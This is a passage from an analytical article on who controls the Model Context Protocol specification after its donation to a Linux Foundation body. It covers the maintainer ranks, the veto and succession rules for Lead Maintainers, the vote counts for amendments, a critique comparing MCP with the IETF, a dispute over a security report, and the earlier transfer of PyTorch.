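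A late proposal or SDK no longer delays the release, but the proposer has to wait instead. An idea that is ready in August 2027 would not be reviewed until late September or published until late March 2028.

The next version, 2027-03-30, follows a modified schedule because the maintainers finished some of the planning in August 2026, before they announced the new cycle. If it arrives on time, it will come 245 days after the July version, the same as the previous gap between versions. The six-month rhythm would begin only with the September release.

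## Who makes the decisions and how far they depend on Anthropic

A group of eight decides what goes into the MCP specification, and four of its members work at Anthropic. Two of those four, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, are the Lead Maintainers and can veto anything the others decide.

Anthropic itself has no seat. Soria Parra (2025) set out the rules in *Model Context Protocol Governance* five months before the donation. He tied membership to individuals, partly to prevent "capture by any single organization". He said the ranks he described reflected how the project already worked, and they remain in place, as does the Leads' veto.

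### The ranks

The current rules come from two of the project's own pages, the Model Context Protocol governance document and its contributor ladder.

| Rank | How someone reaches it | Main powers | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | By contributing in any form | Report problems, join discussions | Maintainers |
| Member | Two to three months of activity, plus sponsors | Open pull requests on the specification, lead a Working Group | Maintainers |
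| Maintainer | Six months as a Member, plus Core Maintainers' approval | Merge changes in one area, such as an SDK | Core Maintainers, by majority vote |
| Core Maintainer | Nomination by a majority of Core Maintainers and approval by the Leads, or direct appointment by the Leads | Vote on proposals and rules, appoint and remove Maintainers | A Lead Maintainer |
| Lead Maintainer | Only by succeeding an earlier Lead | Veto any decision, appoint and remove Core Maintainers | Nobody |

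The ladder dates from SEP-2148, which the maintainers opened in January 2026, a month after the donation. One of the proposal's stated aims was to prevent "organizational capture while welcoming participation from outside Anthropic". A new Member therefore needs two sponsors from different organisations. But sponsorship from one Core Maintainer is also enough, so a Core Maintainer at Anthropic can bring in a colleague without outside support if no existing Member objects within seven days.

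The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter for Core Maintainers than for Leads. When a Working Group can't settle a dispute, the Core Maintainer who resolves it must not share an employer with either side. No such rule applies to a Lead's veto, and under the governance document, Leads are only expected to explain their reasoning in public.

### When a Lead Maintainer leaves

Until December 2025 the project had no rule for replacing a Lead. Soria Parra drafted one, SEP-2085, on 5 December, four days before Anthropic announced the donation. If one Lead leaves, the other appoints the successor. If both leave, the Core Maintainers choose a new Lead by majority vote within 30 days and run the project by two-thirds vote in the meantime. Soria Parra (2025) considered an open election in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* but rejected it as slow and potentially disruptive.

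A Lead serves for life. The Core Maintainers can declare a Lead unable to continue, but the text describes this as a substitute for written notice when the Lead can't give it, so it seems to cover illness or disappearance rather than disagreement. The ladder also allows a role to be revoked for breaches of the code of conduct or for long inactivity, after "appropriate review", but doesn't specify who would review a Lead.

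The one change of Lead so far kept both posts at Anthropic. Justin Spahr-Summers, MCP's co-creator, was a Lead at the time of the donation and is now on the emeritus list, which gives no dates. In April 2026, MCP announced that Delimarsky would join Soria Parra as a Lead. The announcement did not mention Spahr-Summers, but succession is the only route to the post, so Soria Parra, as the remaining Lead, presumably chose Delimarsky. Delimarsky was well qualified, having co-written the authorization specification and led the November 2025 release. Still, Soria Parra could have picked someone from OpenAI or another company, which would have done more for MCP's independence than any rule in the ladder.

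Core Maintainers from outside Anthropic could choose a Lead without the company's agreement only if both Leads left before either named a successor. Four of the six remaining Core Maintainers work outside Anthropic, exactly the number needed for the required majority.

### The people and their employers

The table compares the group on 9 December 2025, the day of the donation, with the roster in early December 2026.

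| Person | At the donation | December 2026 | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead | Lead | Anthropic |
| Justin Spahr-Summers | Lead | Emeritus | Anthropic when he co-created MCP; later employer unconfirmed |
| Den Delimarsky | Core | Lead since April 2026 | Anthropic by April 2026, previously Microsoft |
| Paul Carleton | Core | Core | Anthropic |
| Nick Cooper | Core | Core | OpenAI |
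| Inna Harper | Core | Left January 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Basil Hosmer | Core | Left January 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Che Liu | Possibly Core | Emeritus | Unconfirmed |
| Nick Aldridge | Possibly Core | Emeritus | Unconfirmed |
| Peter Alexander | – | Core since January 2026 | Anthropic |
| Caitie McCaffrey | – | Core since January 2026 | Microsoft |
| Kurtis Van Gent | – | Core since January 2026 | Google |
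| Clare Liguori | – | Core since April 2026 | Amazon Web Services |

Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) gives employers for the three people who joined that month but not for Harper and Hosmer, who left to work on other projects. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) confirms where Liguori, Soria Parra, McCaffrey and Cooper work. The governance roster doesn't list Carleton's employer, but the *Speaker* page for QCon London 2026 and the programme for AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe 2026 place him at Anthropic. Neither the January nor the April announcement mentions Liu or Aldridge, so they were Core Maintainers at some point before 2026 but may have left before the donation.

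The employers of four or five members are unconfirmed, so it's unclear whether Anthropic's share of the group has risen or fallen since the transfer. Three of the four new Core Maintainers came from companies other than Anthropic. Under the ladder, Core Maintainers are asked to consider the breadth of MCP's adoption when they assess candidates. This encourages recruitment from other companies, but the ladder doesn't limit how many Core Maintainers one company may employ.

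The rule that maintainers hold their roles as individuals does little on its own to limit a company's influence, as Delimarsky's career shows. He moved from Microsoft to Anthropic, and his rank did not depend on either employer. If he was already a Core Maintainer when he moved, Microsoft lost a voice in the group and Anthropic gained one without a vote. The rule could also work against Anthropic, because Soria Parra would keep his veto if he left for Google. It does prevent a company from replacing a maintainer whose votes it dislikes. Anthropic can't give Carleton's seat to someone else, though it still pays his salary and can influence how he spends his working day.

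### What it takes to change the rules

A Lead Maintainer must propose any amendment to MCP's governance in writing, giving the exact wording and allowing at least five days for comment. Two-thirds of all Core Maintainers must approve it in a recorded vote. LF Projects, LLC, the Linux Foundation company to which MCP legally belongs, must then consent.

The governance document doesn't explicitly state whether the two Leads count in the vote. It lists them separately from the six Core Maintainers but also describes them as "part of the Core Maintainer group", and the ladder gives them every privilege of a Core Maintainer, so the more natural reading is that there are eight voters. A two-thirds majority would then require six votes, compared with four if the Leads were excluded.

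| | If the Leads vote | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 8 | 6 |
| Votes needed | 6 | 4 |
| Votes held by Anthropic's staff | 4 | 2 |
| Outside votes Anthropic's staff need to pass an amendment | 2 | 2 |
| Votes needed to block | 3 | 3 |
| Can Anthropic's staff block it in the vote? | Yes | No, they are one short |
| Can the four outsiders pass it without Anthropic's votes? | No, they are two short | Yes |

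In practice, the right to propose an amendment matters more than the vote count. Suppose the four Core Maintainers from other companies, along with Carleton and Alexander, want a rule that lets the group remove a Lead, and LF Projects agrees. Those six votes would be enough under either reading, but nobody can hold the vote until Soria Parra or Delimarsky proposes the amendment. Soria Parra justified the restriction as a way to avoid constant changes to the rules. It didn't take a right away from anyone, because the project previously had no amendment procedure, but it lets the two people with the most power decide whether the others can vote to reduce that power.

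Anthropic's staff can't pass an amendment alone with the present roster, but the Leads could change the roster because they appoint and remove Core Maintainers. If they removed two of the four outsiders, Anthropic's four would be two-thirds of a group of six. If Leads don't vote, they would have to remove three. The ladder mentions misconduct and inactivity as grounds for removal, but the governance document gives the Leads the power without listing any. LF Projects could still refuse the amendment, and removing Microsoft's or Google's engineers would be so public that it is hard to imagine Anthropic benefiting from it.

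Anthropic is closer to being able to pass ordinary proposals on its own. The newer voting text requires votes from more than half of all Core Maintainers, which is five of eight, and Anthropic's staff have four. If one more Anthropic employee were appointed, they would have five of nine. If the Leads don't vote, Anthropic's staff have two of the four votes needed, and three more of them would have to be appointed. Either Lead can veto a proposal, so Anthropic can block one without any new appointments.

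### The charge that too few people hold power

In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues argued that MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation concentrate decisions in a small number of technology companies and their employees. They worried that the Leads could favour their employer's models, block features that help its competitors or decline security measures that don't suit it, and that nobody else could hold them to account. They did not claim that anyone had abused this power.

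Their main comparison is with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body responsible for most internet protocols. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a working group. Groups decide by "rough consensus", which the chair sometimes judges by asking people to hum. Each year, the IETF draws ten active contributors at random to form a committee that appoints its leaders, mostly for two-year terms. Attending three of the last five meetings is enough to qualify for the draw. Twenty qualified participants can petition for a recall committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote.

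MCP has no equivalent of the random draw, the fixed terms or the recall. Its two Leads choose the Core Maintainers, who in turn approve the Maintainers.

Bucknall and colleagues also object to the foundation's limit of eight platinum members and to a rule in the charter that, for the first three years, lets any platinum member that has contributed a project veto changes to it. They say Anthropic, Block and OpenAI have this veto. Silver members have no seat on the Governing Board, unlike silver members of two other Linux Foundation funds, the PyTorch Foundation and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Some people also hold more than one role. Soria Parra chairs the foundation's Technical Committee (Google Cloud, *David Soria Parra*), and Cooper sits on both that committee and the board.

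Since the board has no vote on the specification, the criticism of the Lead Maintainers is the stronger part of the paper.

Anyone may suggest a change and follow the discussion. Maintainers must record their decisions and the supporting discussion on the project's Discord server, and they use the same pull-request process as outsiders. These rules make favouritism easier to notice but do little to stop it, since the people who would hear a complaint are the ones who made the decision.

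The mix of employers is a better answer to concerns about dependence on Anthropic. Anthropic's staff currently need at least one outside vote to pass a proposal, and outsiders have done some of the most important work. For example, Van Gent, a Google engineer, led the Working Group behind the removal of sessions. Bucknall and colleagues would reply that a group drawn from Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI is still a group of large technology companies. That is true, but it is a separate problem, because five competitors can stop each other from shaping the protocol in their own favor and still neglect small companies and the public.

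Vendor neutrality means no single company can steer a shared technology to its own advantage. MCP partly meets this standard. Anthropic can't add a feature that suits only Claude unless someone from another company votes for it or the Leads change the membership. But a Lead can block a feature that would help a competitor, even if all seven other members want it.

The right to copy the code and start a rival version is a further check on the Leads. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival is probably infeasible, partly because the companies that might pay for one already support MCP through the foundation. They are surely right about a start-up, but a rival might be feasible for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon acting together, since they control many of the applications that server developers want to reach. That possibility probably restrains the Leads on large questions but not on small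 ones, over which nobody would split the protocol.

There are also doubts about the IETF, the model that MCP falls short of. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that companies pay engineers to take part in the IETF "as individuals", much as they do in MCP. The most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the IETF's draft standards from 2010 to 2019, and critics say that a confrontational culture keeps non-profit groups away. Concentrated authority may also help with security, because two people can push through a fix that a large group would argue about for months.

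None of this explains why a Lead has to be irremovable. The governance document describes MCP's hierarchy as similar to that of PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. PyTorch also gives final authority to a lead maintainer, but a supermajority of its core maintainers can remove that person. SEP-2148 modelled its ladder on Kubernetes, a Linux Foundation project with a seven-member steering committee that active contributors elect for two-year terms. MCP could adopt PyTorch's removal rule without becoming anything like the IETF, and it would lose very little speed.

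### A dispute over a security report

A disagreement in April 2026 gives some idea of who takes responsibility for MCP when an outsider criticises it. To start a server on the user's computer, an application reads a command from a configuration file and runs it. The security company OX Security reported that the official SDKs pass this command to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can influence the configuration can run any program on the machine. Every application that relies on the SDKs' standard code inherits this behaviour.

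One proposed fix would have let applications start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes the configuration is trustworthy. It said application developers were responsible for adding safeguards. An update to the project's security policy then clarified that position, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

Anthropic had a reasonable technical case. Starting a local program means running a command, and the remedy would have broken startup for every existing local server until its developer published the required description. OX Security's concern was also reasonable, since some applications may let untrusted people influence how that command is configured.

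Anthropic rejected the report four months after it had handed MCP to a foundation, and that timing matters more to the question of independence. Someone who disagrees with the project's security policy can appeal to the Core Maintainers and then to the Leads, but both Leads work for Anthropic, and the rules allow no further appeal. One dispute can't show that a more independent group would have decided differently, and the burden of the remedy suggests that it might well have reached the same conclusion.

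### What happened when Meta gave up PyTorch

PyTorch is also the best evidence on whether a transfer like this one changes how other companies behave. Meta moved it to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. The software was already open source, so the move changed who controlled it but not who could use it. Yue and Nagle (2025) used this in *Igniting Innovation* to separate the effect of control from the effect of access.

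The study covered the GitHub contributions of 4,138 people from April 2020 to September 2023. About a third of them worked for Meta and made more than 70% of the code changes. Another 964 contributors worked at 72 other important companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft. The study compared how each group's activity changed around the transfer, using less committed contributors as a comparison group in some of the analysis.

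Participation by the outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher, but the 72 companies made only 7.19% of the code changes over the whole period. Meta's participation rose at first and then fell sharply, so the total number of contributors increased only slightly. An earlier draft, which Osborne summarised, had found no net increase.

Almost all of the lasting increase came from chip makers. Application developers and cloud providers, who mainly use PyTorch, contributed at the same rate as before. Yue and Nagle explain this as a "hold-up" problem. A chip maker has to do a lot of work to make PyTorch run well on its hardware, and that work loses its value if PyTorch's owner later changes direction. The chip maker will invest more once no single company can change PyTorch's direction. Yue and Nagle found the same result when they also used contributors to TensorFlow, Google's competing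 framework, as a comparison. Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, but neither had a role in the study.

MCP's closest equivalents to chip makers are probably the companies that build servers and hosting services specifically for it. They have the most to lose from an unwelcome change, so they should respond most to a credible promise of neutrality. PyTorch's experience suggests that such a promise can work even when one person keeps the final say. But PyTorch's core maintainers can remove that person, which makes the promise easier to believe. Also, MCP's main corporate users had already committed to it before the donation.

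If Anthropic lost interest and withdrew, as Meta did, MCP would become more independent but lose many of the people who do the work. The roster shows no sign of this yet. A year after the donation, Anthropic still employs both Leads and two of the six other Core Maintainers.
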